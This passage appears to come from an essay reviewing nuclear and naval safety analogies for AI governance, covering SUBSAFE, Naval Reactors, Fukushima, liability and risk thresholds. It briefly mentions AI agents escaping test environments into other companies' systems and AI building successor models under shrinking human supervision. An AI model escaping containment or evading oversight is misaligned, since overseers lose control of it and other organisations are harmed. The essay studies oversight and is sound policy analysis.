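Hatz sorts the works into four groups. The first group covers the early years of nuclear technology, and several works in it question the value of secrecy. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and concludes that an AI project could not count on a long lead in which to finish its safety work. Others in this group study the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, and conclude that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's advantage.

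The second group studies strategy between states. Most of these scholars think "arms race" is the wrong name for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. Some adapt deterrence theory, proposing for example that states could discourage one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Stafford and colleagues built a model of technology races in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. A company that adopted naval-style checks could also increase the danger if it used them to justify moving faster.

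Works in the third group propose international institutions, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most also stress the model's limits. Uranium is easier for inspectors to find than software is, private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about the risks. Several researchers therefore propose monitoring advanced computer chips instead of software.

### What researchers take from civil reactors

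The fourth group, on safety regulation within a country, is the natural place for a naval example. Its authors mostly use civil nuclear power, along with aviation, medicines and finance, and they take four things from it:

- **Burden of proof.** Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance, a principle they call "affirmative safety".
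- **Outside oversight.** Several authors treat the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a possible model and want one external body with a clear mandate and deep technical knowledge. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors check a company's governance and security, but reserve the most safety-critical model tests for public bodies.
- **Liability.** Trout examines nuclear law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits what it must pay and requires insurance.
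- **Incident reports.** Ortega wants AI developers to decide beforehand which events they must report.

SUBSAFE would support the first of these, and Naval Reactors would support the last, since its staff report even blown fuses. But Naval Reactors is a poor precedent for outside oversight because it regulates itself. The Navy also offers little guidance on liability, since the government owns the ships and carries the risk.

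Civil reactors are a sensible choice for these authors because private companies run them under a public regulator, much as companies would run AI under most of the bills before Congress. Still, anyone arguing for affirmative safety could use Sullivan's testimony.

Hatz also defends the nuclear analogy against the common complaint that AI is too different, arguing that researchers use it in three ways that do not depend on close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, they learn which policies would fail for AI and why, and they cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to get radical proposals considered now.

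This defence gives limited help to people who cite the Navy. A proposal that AI companies adopt a SUBSAFE certificate is a direct transfer, and Hatz accepts that direct transfers require close similarity. The Navy example suits the second use better. People can learn about AI tests by asking why they are weaker evidence than weld inspections, even if no company ever issues a certificate. The third use comes close to rhetorical comparison.

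### How a comparison can steer policy

Matthijs Maas argues in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI report, that comparisons can affect what people invent and fund, which researchers study the results, which problems reach lawmakers, which remedies seem natural, and how courts classify a new technology. For example, the American military long described the internet as "cyberspace", a place for conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of a separate military command for it.

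Metaphors have a limited effect on opinion. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups recommended tougher policing, but the majority was larger among those who read about a beast. A naval comparison may likewise shift opinion slightly without deciding the outcome.

Maas lists 55 comparisons for AI. One is with nuclear weapons, which draws attention to races between states and the spread of the technology. Neither reactors nor submarines have an entry, though Perrow's normal accidents appear under AI as a "complex adaptive system". Maas suggests asking what a comparison emphasizes, what it leaves out and which others are available. Applied to the nuclear examples, those questions give roughly these answers:

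| Comparison | Remedies that come to mind | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, deterrence, control of materials | Everyday use by millions of people |
| Manhattan Project | A large, secret government programme | Private companies already lead |
| Civil reactors | Licences, resident inspectors, operator liability | People can copy a released model |
| Naval Reactors | One expert head with authority from design to disposal | Competing companies with many customers |
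| SUBSAFE | A certificate that several offices must approve | Nobody has an agreed test for safe behaviour |

McLemore and Jimenez started from Rickover's example and looked for a person to put in charge. If they had started from SUBSAFE, they might have asked who should have the authority to refuse a certificate.

### Gibbons and the Manhattan Project

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. Gibbons writes that the comparison with weapons has prevailed over all others. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and identifies command and control, safety,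 and the Manhattan Project framing as neglected parts of the analogy.

The objection to the Manhattan Project framing concerns programmes meant to win a race. It therefore applies to people who want someone like Rickover to get AI weapons built quickly, but much less to those who want to copy the Navy's inspections. Rickover's own programme grew out of the Manhattan Project, but a defender of the naval comparison can accept the objection to racing and still argue for adopting the Navy's safety practices.

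An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful for command and control because it shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. The same concern applies to Naval Reactors, which has a single director, although the director answers to the President and Congress and so is more accountable than a company's chief executive. SUBSAFE offers a better example because no single official can certify a submarine, and an AI company could apply the same rule to releasing models.

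Gibbons also notes that AI differs from nuclear weapons in an important way, because the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who use it. This weakens both naval programmes as analogies for AI, since the Navy never hands a reactor or a submarine to the public. Requiring several signatures for a release would make the decision more careful but would not control what users did next.

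AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises the related objection that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials. The article is about stopping the spread of weapons, but copying is a problem for SUBSAFE's methods too. A submarine that loses its certificate has to stay on the surface. A company can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. The naval comparison therefore works much better for models that stay on the company's computers.

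Some critics of the weapons analogy would not object to a naval one. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors are domestic programmes, so an analogy with them at least addresses domestic governance, which LaRoche and Panda prioritise.

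In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to historical analogies more generally. He argues that people facing an uncertain future usually pick stories that ended well, and that the comfort misleads them. One of his examples is the nuclear arms race, which seems reassuring now that we know the superpowers survived it. The naval record is at least as reassuring. Writers cite the American submarine force because it succeeded, and few of them would be recommending its methods if one of its reactors had melted down in port.

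The Columbia Board's use of the Navy is the best answer to Tooze. The Board held NASA to the Navy's standard and found that it fell short, so the comparison offered NASA no comfort. The SUBSAFE story also begins with 129 deaths and a shipyard that had seen the bad test results. This answer is convincing when a writer uses the Navy to show what an AI company lacks, but not when a writer cites the accident-free record as a reason to expect that AI will turn out well.

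### Fukushima and the limits of good paperwork

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, avoid many of these objections by choosing a different nuclear disaster, a reactor meltdown, which they compare with a takeover by misaligned AI. Both are accidents with a useful technology, and both could cause more damage than the industry could pay for. Kierans and colleagues want the argument about who pays to begin before such an accident happens.

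Their warning comes from Japan before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. They draw on research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Operators followed the formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. In 2008, for instance, the Fukushima plant's owner calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. It asked for more study and had not raised its defences when a wave of about that size arrived three years later.

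Kierans and colleagues think AI companies could repeat the pattern with models they use internally. A company might let its best AI help build the next one for months, with less and less human supervision, without regulators seeing any of it. To prevent this, they propose changes to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would document how they dealt with safety problems, which risks they accepted, and why. They would also limit how much they relied on automated processes to judge risk.

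They argue that even a voluntary standard can have legal force. In a 1932 case, an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for skipping an inexpensive precaution that its competitors also skip. The naval comparison may therefore have a practical use, because signed records of safety tests are fairly cheap and SUBSAFE shows that an organization can keep them for decades.

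Fukushima is nevertheless a serious warning for anyone who wants to copy SUBSAFE, which depends on paperwork. A defender could reply that SUBSAFE's documents refer to physical tests, that people outside the programme manager's control audit them, and that the Navy recognised its own complacency in the 1980s. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. SUBSAFE compares well on the independence of its oversight, and Naval Reactors less well.

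The reply does not cover requirements that are themselves wrong, as some of Thresher's were. Perfect records would have shown that Fukushima's sea defences met their standard, but the standard was too low. Kroll and colleagues describe one remedy from high-assurance engineering, bringing in curmudgeons and critics during development to dwell on the worst cases. An AI company would need such people before it wrote its list of tests, because afterwards they could only check that someone had followed the list.

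Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding good documentation by limiting liability. Limits like those in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps how much American nuclear operators must pay after an accident, could in their view encourage AI companies to seek certification from a federal body. But a company that knows its losses are limited has less reason to prevent the largest accidents. If certification depends on documents, the company also has a new reason to produce good documents about bad practices, which Kierans and colleagues wanted to avoid.

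### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers and safety groups of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its standards. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI. They still want AI to meet the kind of risk limits that nuclear engineers developed during the Cold War.

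Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it, and thought that in a democracy technical experts should do the measuring and leave the decision to society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both.

Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of the "safety case", which in safety engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Society sets the limit first, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set the target, which lets the company choose its own standard. They also criticize Anthropic for promising evidence that its models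 will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

"Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one. In AI, it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model, often without specifying where the model will be used.

The same could easily happen to naval terms. A company could call its ordinary test logs "objective quality evidence" and its safety team an "independent technical authority", even if the chief executive could overrule that team. Defenders of the comparison can avoid this by insisting on the practice as well as the name, so that a company that releases a model despite missing evidence does not count as following SUBSAFE.

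Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels as an example of a real numerical standard. Engineers use these levels to state how often a protective system may fail when needed. The table lists the highest failure rate for each level and the number of failure-free trials that would support it at 95 per cent confidence, calculated with the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to naval reactors.

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate | Trials needed with no failure |
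|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A company could apply this to a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. Even a perfect score on the 130 test runs of airline agents described earlier would support only level 1. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers keep inventing new methods.

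Choosing the right kind of limit is also difficult. Starr suggested that the upper limit for nuclear power should be about one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. This limits individual risk, the chance that any one person dies in a year, rather than societal risk, which concerns single events that kill many people. A technology that kills one in 10,000 people every year creates the same individual risk as one with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, but almost anyone would consider the second far worse.

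Khlaaf and Myers West associate a heavy emphasis on societal risk with autocracies, and regard talk of existential risk from AI as speculative. But they also report that Starr thought democracies use both scales, and a government worried about rare disasters needs the societal one. Their dismissal of existential risk is less convincing now that AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Their complaint that companies have set no numerical limits is still valid.

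The charge is too broad where it covers safety groups. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by staff of SaferAI, one such group. It calls for regulators to compare developers' risk estimates with limits society has set in advance, and it objects that a model's score on a capability test does not measure the resulting harm. Khlaaf and Myers West could agree with both points.

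Starr's principle creates a further problem for the naval comparison, because he grouped military organizations with autocratic governments as bodies that put the welfare of the whole above that of individuals. Rickover is a partial counterexample, since he set stricter radiation limits for his sailors than the rules required. But he decided this himself, and by Starr's standard an engineer should not have the last word on acceptable risk. Defenders might answer that Congress could have removed Rickover's authority. That is a fair defence of the Navy, but no elected body has given AI companies comparable authority, so even a company that copied SUBSAFE perfectly would need someone else to decide how much risk the public should bear.

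Touzet and colleagues give the most direct account of what SUBSAFE could contribute. They compare submarine operations, including SUBSAFE, with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and finance. All five fields combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers have trouble giving such guarantees because they train models rather than design their internal workings part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into provably safe AI.

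Until that exists, a defender of the Navy's methods could turn to the high-reliability research. Kroll and colleagues report that, according to this research, organizations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable components if they actively manage the weaknesses. For example, a company could let an AI agent propose refunds but require a clerk to review every large one before it is paid. That works only while the clerk can judge the proposals and has time to refuse them.
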